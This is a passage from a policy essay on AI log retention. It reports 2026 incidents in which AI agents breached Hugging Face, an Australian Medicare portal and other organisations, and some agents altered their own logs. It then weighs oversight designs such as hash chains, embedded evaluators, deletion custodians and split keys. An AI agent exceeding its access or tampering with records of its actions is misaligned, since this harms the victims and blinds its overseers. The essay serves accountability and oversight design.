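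OpenAI set that scope, which excluded the agents' activity in May, their later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure and the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It also limited the report to 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, although METR had used more than 100 in a private version. METR says that, apart from cases marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

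Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) relays the complaint that these terms gave the researchers only six days on site. That seems less serious than the limited scope, because OpenAI had extended the visit from the planned two days. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* said that nobody could call the report independent in any sense. That is too harsh, given that METR contradicted OpenAI on the agents' motive.

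More worryingly, METR's researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and they acknowledge in the report that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who needs a developer's permission to see the next set of logs has a reason to soften criticism based on the current set.

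The researchers also depended on OpenAI for their tools. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, so AI agents did most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told the *New York Times* that the analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The researchers couldn't question the main model directly because OpenAI had restricted access to it. METR asks for the ability to do so in future cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

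### What Anthropic found in its old transcripts

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its tests. *Who Can Say No?* reports that the company found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic published the first three at the end of July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the misconfigured tests back to April.

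This is better evidence for the developers than the Hugging Face case, because no alarm in Anthropic's own systems prompted its search. The search also shows the value of keeping complete test logs for months. Anthropic found four incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 35,000. If it had kept a random 1% of its transcripts, it would have had about a 4% chance of keeping any of the four.

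But outsiders initially had to trust Anthropic that the same files didn't contain a fifth incident. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR is now investigating, and that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see.

Published incidents also can't show how often a developer finds something and doesn't disclose it. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, told the *New York Times* that he believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because reporting such incidents was still voluntary.

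### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The government's systems didn't detect the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

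OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing older training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that collects statements by OpenAI and reports in *The Guardian* and TechCrunch. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

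The case supports both sides. OpenAI reported a breach that the victim had missed, only because it still had an eight-week-old log. But OpenAI also decided when to tell the victim, and evidence it didn't hold could have been deleted during the delay of nearly four weeks. For example, if the Australian agency deleted its web server's logs after 75 days (an invented figure), the entries for 18 June would have disappeared on 1 September. A warning in mid-August would have given the agency about two weeks to save them, but the email of 10 September would have arrived nine days too late.

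The agency also took time to act. It read the email the next day, told Australia's cyber-intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

OpenAI says that its review found "no evidence of patient records being accessed". That is reassuring only if its logs are complete, and METR had just found gaps in most of the transcripts from another OpenAI incident. The Australian agency can check the claim if it still has its own server's records. Otherwise, it has to rely mainly on OpenAI, whose agent broke in, for an account of what the agent took.

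These three cases make it hard to argue that developers always hide bad news, but all three began with internal tests or training, where a developer needs the logs for its own research and no customer is asking it to delete them. A developer has much less use for one consumer's old chat, and deleting it pleases people who care about privacy. The 2026 disclosures are therefore weak evidence about what a developer would do with a log in which a chatbot gave one patient dangerous advice.

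### Tesla's missing crash file

Older disputes about other kinds of records show what can happen when whoever holds them expects a lawsuit. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped.

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a crash that killed a woman and injured a man. Evidence at the 2025 trial showed that the car had sent a file of crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. For years, Tesla told the man and the woman's family that it didn't have the file. After their expert recovered traces of it from the car's computer, Tesla found the file on its own servers. Tesla's lawyer admitted that the company had handled the data clumsily but denied that it had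 hidden anything.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom later refused to overturn the verdict. The jury was deciding whether Tesla's car and warnings were defective, so its verdict doesn't prove that Tesla concealed the file on purpose. Whatever Tesla's motive, the victims had to wait for the data.

They could have an expert examine the wrecked car, which Tesla didn't control. Most people harmed by a chatbot would have no equivalent evidence, because a chatbot like ChatGPT runs on its developer's servers. People also know immediately after a fatal crash that the data matters, whereas a chatbot's bad advice may go unnoticed until the log has been deleted.

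### Google's disappearing staff chats

Google's internal chat system deleted messages after 24 hours unless employees turned on chat history. When Epic Games and others sued Google over its app store, Google left employees to decide which conversations to preserve. In March 2023 Judge James Donato ruled that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to keep the chats and had intended to deprive its opponents of them. He later allowed the jury in Epic's case to infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google, and in December 2023 the jury decided for Epic.

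Two other federal judges criticised the same practice without punishing it. In the government's search case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta declined in August 2024 to impose sanctions, partly because they wouldn't have changed his decision on liability. Judge Leonie Brinkema took a similar approach in the advertising case in April 2025, having found Google liable on the surviving evidence. Three rulings are too few to estimate how often courts punish lost records, but they suggest that a company can lose evidence across several cases and face a penalty in only one. A single penalty across several cases would not be enough to make the developer in the illustration above keep its logs.

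The Google cases are a closer parallel to AI logs than the Tesla case in one respect, because a default setting deleted the chats without an executive having to order it. But staff chats can reveal what managers knew and intended, whereas an interaction log mainly shows what the product did. Google's employees could also avoid writing something down if they expected a court to read it. A chatbot's user has no such reason to be careful, so a log of her questions and the model's answers may be a more candid record than any email between executives.

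Judge Donato could also find intent because employees had made choices about individual conversations, which an AI developer's fixed deletion schedule doesn't involve.

### Chats that families could not get

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut, and then himself. The executor of her estate, First County Bank, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that December. The bank alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and that OpenAI refused to give the estate the complete chats. Much of what the estate knew about the chats came from videos of them that Soelberg had posted online.

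This is one side's account in a court filing, and the accusation is that OpenAI withheld chats, not that it deleted them. OpenAI could also have a legitimate reason to refuse, since the chats belonged to the son and the executor represents his mother. A developer would protect its users' privacy poorly if it gave a dead man's conversations to anyone who claimed an interest in them.

Yet refusing to hand over logs for long enough can have nearly the same effect as deleting them. The estate had to write its complaint without knowing what the chatbot said in the conversations Soelberg hadn't filmed. If OpenAI still had those conversations, it could read them in full before choosing its defence.

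The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, were in a different position because they found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone. They quoted them at length in the complaint they filed that August, without having to ask OpenAI for permission. OpenAI responded in November that the quotations lacked context, and it used its own copy to give the court fuller transcripts under seal. If Adam had deleted the chats, or used a temporary one, OpenAI might have held the only copy for a few weeks, and his parents wouldn't have known to ask for it.

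## Ways to take retention decisions out of the developer's hands

The mildest limits on a developer's power over its logs make tampering visible but still let the developer delete them. Stronger limits let outsiders read the logs, and the strictest give someone else a copy, a key or a veto over deletion. The developer's conflict of interest is a reason to consider all of these, but the strict ones cost more and create their own privacy risks.

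### A log that reveals changes

A tamper-evident log relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces a 32-byte fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one.

Take an agent that pays a customer's bills, with four entries in its log:

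- m₁: the customer asks the agent to pay a plumber €900
- m₂: the agent sends €9,000
- m₃: the customer says she needs the money back because she is having cancer treatment
- m₄: the agent tells her that the payment was correct

For each entry, the recording software picks a long random number, called a salt, and hashes the salt and the entry together. The result is a commitment:

cᵢ = H(saltᵢ ‖ mᵢ)

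H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The software then links the commitments into a chain, beginning with an agreed value h₀:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ cᵢ)

The last value, h₄, therefore depends on all four entries. The developer keeps the entries, salts and commitments, and sends h₄ to an outsider such as a regulator.

If the developer later changes €9,000 to €900 in m₂ and recomputes c₂, then h₂, h₃ and h₄ also change, and the new h₄ doesn't match the regulator's. If the developer leaves the old c₂ in place, the chain still matches, but hashing the altered entry with its salt no longer gives c₂. Either way, an investigator can see that someone changed the entry.

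The customer can still have her remark about cancer erased. The developer deletes m₃ and its salt but keeps c₃. An investigator can still calculate h₃ from h₂ and c₃, and then h₄, which still matches. The investigator can also see that a third entry existed and that its text is gone. If c₃ had been computed without a salt, someone who suspected what the customer had said could hash a few likely sentences and compare the results with c₃. Once the developer has deleted the salt, nobody can test a guess. A privacy regulator might still treat c₃ as personal data while it is linked to the customer's account.

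### What the chain can't do

If the software never recorded the €9,000 payment, the chain would still verify. A matching chain also does not prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

The chain doesn't prevent deletion either. The developer could destroy all four entries, leaving the regulator with 32 bytes from which nobody could reconstruct anything. Those bytes would still make it hard for the developer to claim that it never had a log. A gap doesn't show why the text is missing, so the developer should add an entry for each deletion, recording the reason and who approved it.

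Until h₄ reaches the outsider, the developer can rewrite the entries and calculate a new chain. If it sends a value every hour, it has up to an hour to do this. A developer could also keep two chains and show one to a regulator and the other to a court, unless the regulator and the court compare values. Zhang identifies this risk and says his system doesn't yet include such a comparison.

Zhang's software uses a tree instead of a chain. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000, the developer needs only 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. With a chain, it might need thousands of commitments, about 320 kilobytes in all. With either design, an injured customer could check her own entry without reading anyone else's.

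This option adds little delay and requires little data. Zhang measured a median delay of under 1.3 milliseconds per action, and sending a hash every hour takes about 280 kilobytes a year. The outsider holds no text that a thief could read, a rival could copy or a court could demand. A corrupt outsider could still help the developer by replacing the stored hash, but publishing the hash prevents this. In 1995 Surety, a company that certifies when documents existed, began printing hashes in the classified pages of *The New York Times*.

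### Who should write the log

The recording software should be separate from the agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* recommends treating an agent as an untrusted user of a computer, whose every action must pass through more trusted software. In all four agents its researchers tested, the checks on file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming messages. An attacker who took over that code might be able to bypass the checks and reach the log.

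Agents may also alter their own logs, as some did in 2026. METR argues that developers should now protect monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure.

One option is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and copies everything that passes between them. *Agentic process evidence* lists this as a way to record an agent without relying on the agent's own software to report events. The paper describes a design and doesn't report results from a working system. A proxy also misses anything the agent does by a route it doesn't monitor, such as running a command.

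The best place for the recorder is probably the point where software decides whether to allow a tool call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that this decision should take into account who delegated the task, the requested action and its target. If the recorder stores the same details, an investigator can tell whether the customer authorised the €9,000 payment or the agent exceeded its instructions.

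The developer could still switch off a recorder that is separate from the agent. To help protect the log from the developer, the customer's software could receive a signed copy of the commitment as a receipt each time the agent acted. If the developer's chain later lacked that commitment, the customer could prove that an entry was missing. Payment services and other companies whose systems the agent uses could also collect receipts.

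### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. These researchers can read logs and ask what they mean, unlike a regulator that holds only hashes.

Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly.

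METR can't see customer data, however. This protects users, but it also prevents METR from checking what Claude told a particular patient or what an agent did with a customer's money. The arrangement is much more useful for examining Anthropic's internal agents.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four may receive training and evaluation data and access to monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. Apollo will also see records of flagged behaviour and interventions.

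Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons including security and intellectual property. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI in the copyright case. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages might show why a company had shortened a retention period. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

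None of these reported terms requires a company to keep logs for a set period or lets an evaluator stop a deletion. A company could delete a worrying transcript on schedule days after an evaluator read it. *Who Can Say No?* describes the general problem that outside evaluators can look and warn but can't stop anything.

A simple change to evaluators' contracts could let them place a temporary hold on any log they are examining, so that the developer could not delete it in the meantime. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that companies record each important decision before acting on it, with the name of the person responsible and any objections, and that an outside supervisor hold the evidence. If a company treated cutting its retention period from 90 days to 30 as such a decision, the supervisor could see whether its safety staff had objected.

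Even without a hold, evaluators who test a company's monitoring may find actions that its logs miss, which would show that the company isn't recording enough. A METR employee and a researcher from Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

### The price of outside access

Embedded evaluation needs skilled people for long periods. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of only six weeks. A company with thousands of agents can produce far more material in that time than a small team can read.

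Evaluators may also become too close to the company they are checking, a problem known as capture. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for an evaluation by Accenture, a consultancy it already runs a joint business group with. Other evaluators have published an open letter opposing such significant commercial ties. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. This would remove one source of pressure, but Anthropic would still choose which evaluators to admit.

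Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the same information may be commercially valuable and necessary for judging a risk. A transcript could show how a model overcame a safety control and also reveal an unreleased training method. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts who can know what, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). These measures are a reasonable response to the concern, though no outside group can promise perfect security. In 2026, thieves stole a key METR had for using public models, and attackers probed its public systems later that year. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

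Evaluators who take notes or copy logs also give litigants another place to look for evidence. They can reduce that risk by reading the logs only on the company's machines, but then the company has the only copy.

### Illinois's audit law

From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have published the required safety framework and are following it. In July, DLA Piper (2026) described the act as the only American AI law with such a requirement.

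The law guards against auditor capture better than the voluntary programmes do. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. DLA Piper mentions a draft federal bill under which the government would license and oversee auditors, so they would answer to someone other than their client.

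SB 315 gives auditors access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may stop them from taking notes, copying material or removing it from the building. Although these restrictions protect trade secrets, they also prevent auditors from preserving a transcript that the developer is about to delete.

The audit rules require the developer to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years, and any information it redacts from published documents for five years. The rules set no retention period for logs, so a regulator in 2031 might read that an auditor examined the logs of a dangerous test in 2028 but have no way to examine them herself.

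An auditor who visits once a year also misses most of the logs that a developer deletes quickly. If action logs are kept for 30 days, an auditor who arrives on 1 December can see only those from November, or about 8% of the year. A developer that knew the date could avoid questionable activity in November. If the developer promised longer storage in its safety framework, the auditor would have more to check, since she audits compliance with the framework.

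The Act exempts auditors' working papers held by the state from freedom-of-information requests. Journalists and competitors therefore can't get the papers that way, but the exemption doesn't itself protect the papers from a subpoena.

### Brokers' messages and flight recorders

In some industries, companies already have limited control over records that might be used against them. From 1997, Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required brokers that kept such records electronically to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2023, brokers may instead use a system that tracks every change and deletion and can recreate the original record.

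Airliners carry a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder. After an accident in the United States, the airline must preserve the recordings until the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, takes custody.

| Stage | A broker's business messages | A cockpit recording |
|---|---|---|
| When the record is new | The broker holds it | The airline holds it, on the aircraft |
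| If nothing happens | The broker keeps it for at least three years | The recorder overwrites it, after two hours on many American aircraft |
| After an investigation begins | The broker keeps the original and gives regulators copies | The airline preserves it, and then the NTSB takes custody |
| If the company won't cooperate | A designated executive or outside company must supply it | The NTSB can go to court |

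The last safeguard in Rule 17a-4 originally depended on an outside company. Brokers objected to giving an outsider access to their systems, and since 2023 the SEC has let them name a senior executive instead. AI developers would probably make the same objection, so a law that required outside custodians could easily lose that requirement in a later amendment.

Both systems have failed in ways relevant to AI logs. In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 financial firms whose staff had discussed business on personal phones. Erase-proof storage could not preserve those messages because they never reached it.

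In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. The plane landed safely, but nobody switched off the cockpit recorder in time, so it recorded over the emergency. In May 2024 Congress passed a law to extend the recordings to 25 hours.

Storing logs for a few hours, with a duty to preserve them after an accident, would suit an agent that shuts down a factory, because people would notice immediately. The broker's rule is a better model for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because the error may go unnoticed for months.

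### A second party's consent to deletion

A legislature could leave logs with the developer but require an independent custodian to approve their deletion. The routine might work like this:

1. When a batch of logs reaches the end of its retention period, the developer sends the custodian a list of hashes, dates and types of system. It doesn't send any text.
2. The custodian compares the list with open complaints, incident reports and legal holds.
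3. It blocks the deletion of any logs that match and releases the rest. If it doesn't answer within a week, the developer may delete everything on the list.
4. The developer adds each deletion to the tamper-evident log.

Storage software can enforce the custodian's decision. Amazon's cloud storage, for example, offers a lock that stops even the account's owner from deleting a file before a set date. The only way around the lock is to close the whole account, so the custodian would also need control over the account to stop a developer from doing that.

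This form of outside control is inexpensive because the custodian stores only lists and can automate most of its work. The custodian sees no trade secrets and has almost nothing to surrender under a subpoena. The loss of privacy falls mainly on users whose logs it prevents from being deleted. It could approve a user's own deletion request immediately unless the log was already under a hold, and tell the user if it refused.

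The custodian might start approving every deletion, particularly if the developer paid it. It would be better to fund the custodian through a public levy on developers, and it could publish how many deletions it blocked. Even an honest custodian would allow the deletion of logs showing harm that nobody had noticed, because no complaint would match them. It could also block the deletion of a small random sample of logs, but that would preserve few logs of rare accidents.

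An investigator would also still depend on the developer to search the logs.

### A copy held outside the company

Keeping a copy of the logs with an independent body reduces dependence on the developer. The recorder would send each entry to that body as the entry was written, and the developer couldn't delete or alter the copy. The body would also need technical documentation and its own search tools, or it would have to ask the developer what the logs meant.

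A body that stored the logs would spend far more on engineers, security and people who can interpret them than on storage. If an agent service ran a million tasks a day and each left two megabytes of logs, six months of logs would occupy about 365 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost about $7,300 a month.

Outside custody carries a much greater privacy risk than hashes or a veto. Every copy gives attackers another target, and a body that held logs from several developers would be a more attractive target than any one developer. Supporters can answer that the body doesn't need ordinary conversations and could take only the action logs of agents that move money or change other people's systems. These logs usually contain less intimate material, though an agent that reads its user's email will copy some of it into its log.

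Developers would also worry about trade secrets, because action logs can contain hidden instructions, proprietary code and written reasoning that a competitor could use to train its own model. Confidentiality rules like METR's would help, but the body would hold far more material than a visiting evaluator sees.

American litigants can subpoena third parties for relevant records, so they could also seek the logs from the custodian that holds the copy. OpenAI spent months resisting demands for users' chats in the copyright case, and a custodian with no customers to lose might give in sooner. Legislators could limit this access as they have for cockpit recordings. American law restricts both the NTSB's publication of those recordings and their use in lawsuits, but a judge may allow a party to obtain one if it needs the recording for a fair trial. AI logs would need a similar exception, because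 otherwise a law meant to preserve evidence would keep it from the person who was harmed.

### Dividing the key

Encryption would let an independent body store the copy without being able to read it. But if only the developer held the key, the developer could delete it and make the copy useless. Splitting the key into two halves that are both needed for decryption has the same weakness, because destroying either half makes the copy unreadable.

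A method published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979 avoids this. It can divide a key K into three shares so that any two recover it and one alone reveals nothing. The software picks a random number a and calculates each share from the formula:

s(x) = K + ax (mod p)

Here p is a prime number, and "mod p" means taking the remainder after dividing by p. With toy values of p = 17, K = 5 and a = 3 (real keys are about 77 digits long), the shares for x = 1, 2 and 3 are 8, 11 and 14. Anyone with the second and third shares can subtract 11 from 14 to get a = 3, then calculate K as 11 − 2 × 3 = 5. Someone who has only the second share learns nothing about K, because every possible K would give a share of 11 for some value of a.

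If the log's encryption key is split into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it, no single holder can open the log or destroy it by deleting a share. Scheduled deletion also becomes simple, because once two holders delete their shares, nobody can read the log, even if an encrypted copy survives in a backup. This works only if no one has kept a copy of the key. Someone must also stop the developer from deleting the encrypted file itself.

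Who holds the shares matters as much as the mathematics. If the developer, its business customer and an independent body held them, the developer and the customer could together destroy a log that embarrassed them both. Giving the customer's share to a court would prevent this, but a court would probably take longer to open a log in an emergency.

The main drawback for the developer is inconvenience. Its engineers need logs to fix faults, so it would keep an ordinary working copy for, say, 30 days and rely on the sealed copy afterwards. Anyone who stole the sealed copy would need two shares to read it, which reduces the risk to privacy and trade secrets. A subpoena to one holder wouldn't produce readable text either, though a court with authority over two could order both to cooperate. Anyone trying to capture the system would also have to win over two holders. But the system could lose evidence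 if two holders mislaid their shares.

### Which failures each option prevents

The table assumes that everyone follows the rules of each arrangement except the developer, which may try to avoid them.

| Option | Non-recording | Alteration | Early deletion | Selective disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain, with its latest value held outside | No | Reveals changes made after the value was sent | Reveals a gap but doesn't prevent it | Reveals missing entries if an investigator gets the whole chain |
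| Separate recorder run by the developer | Catches what passes through it | Stops the agent, not the developer | No | No |
| Embedded evaluators | May notice gaps | May notice inconsistencies | No | Partly, within the access the developer allows |
| Illinois's annual audit | May notice gaps | May notice inconsistencies | No | Partly, for material that still exists |
| Consent to deletion | No | Only if the storage also blocks changes | Prevents it for logs the custodian holds back | No |
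| Outside copy | No | Prevents it once the copy arrives | Prevents it | Prevents it for everything in the copy |
| Outside copy with a key in three shares | No | Prevents it once the copy arrives | Prevents it unless two holders agree | Prevents it if the other two holders open the copy |

Every form of custody needs a separate recorder and someone to test that it works. Hash chains take little enough computation to use on almost any log, and I think developers have no good reason not to use them for agents. Custody is harder to justify for ordinary chats, because requiring consent before deletion would intrude less than giving an outside body everyone's conversations.

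The case for a sealed outside copy is strongest for agents that can spend money or enter other companies' systems, because these agents can harm people who never agreed to the developer's terms and have no account from which to download a log. Six months of sealed storage would preserve much more evidence than the 30 days many developers now allow. Neither the developer nor the custodian could read the archive alone.
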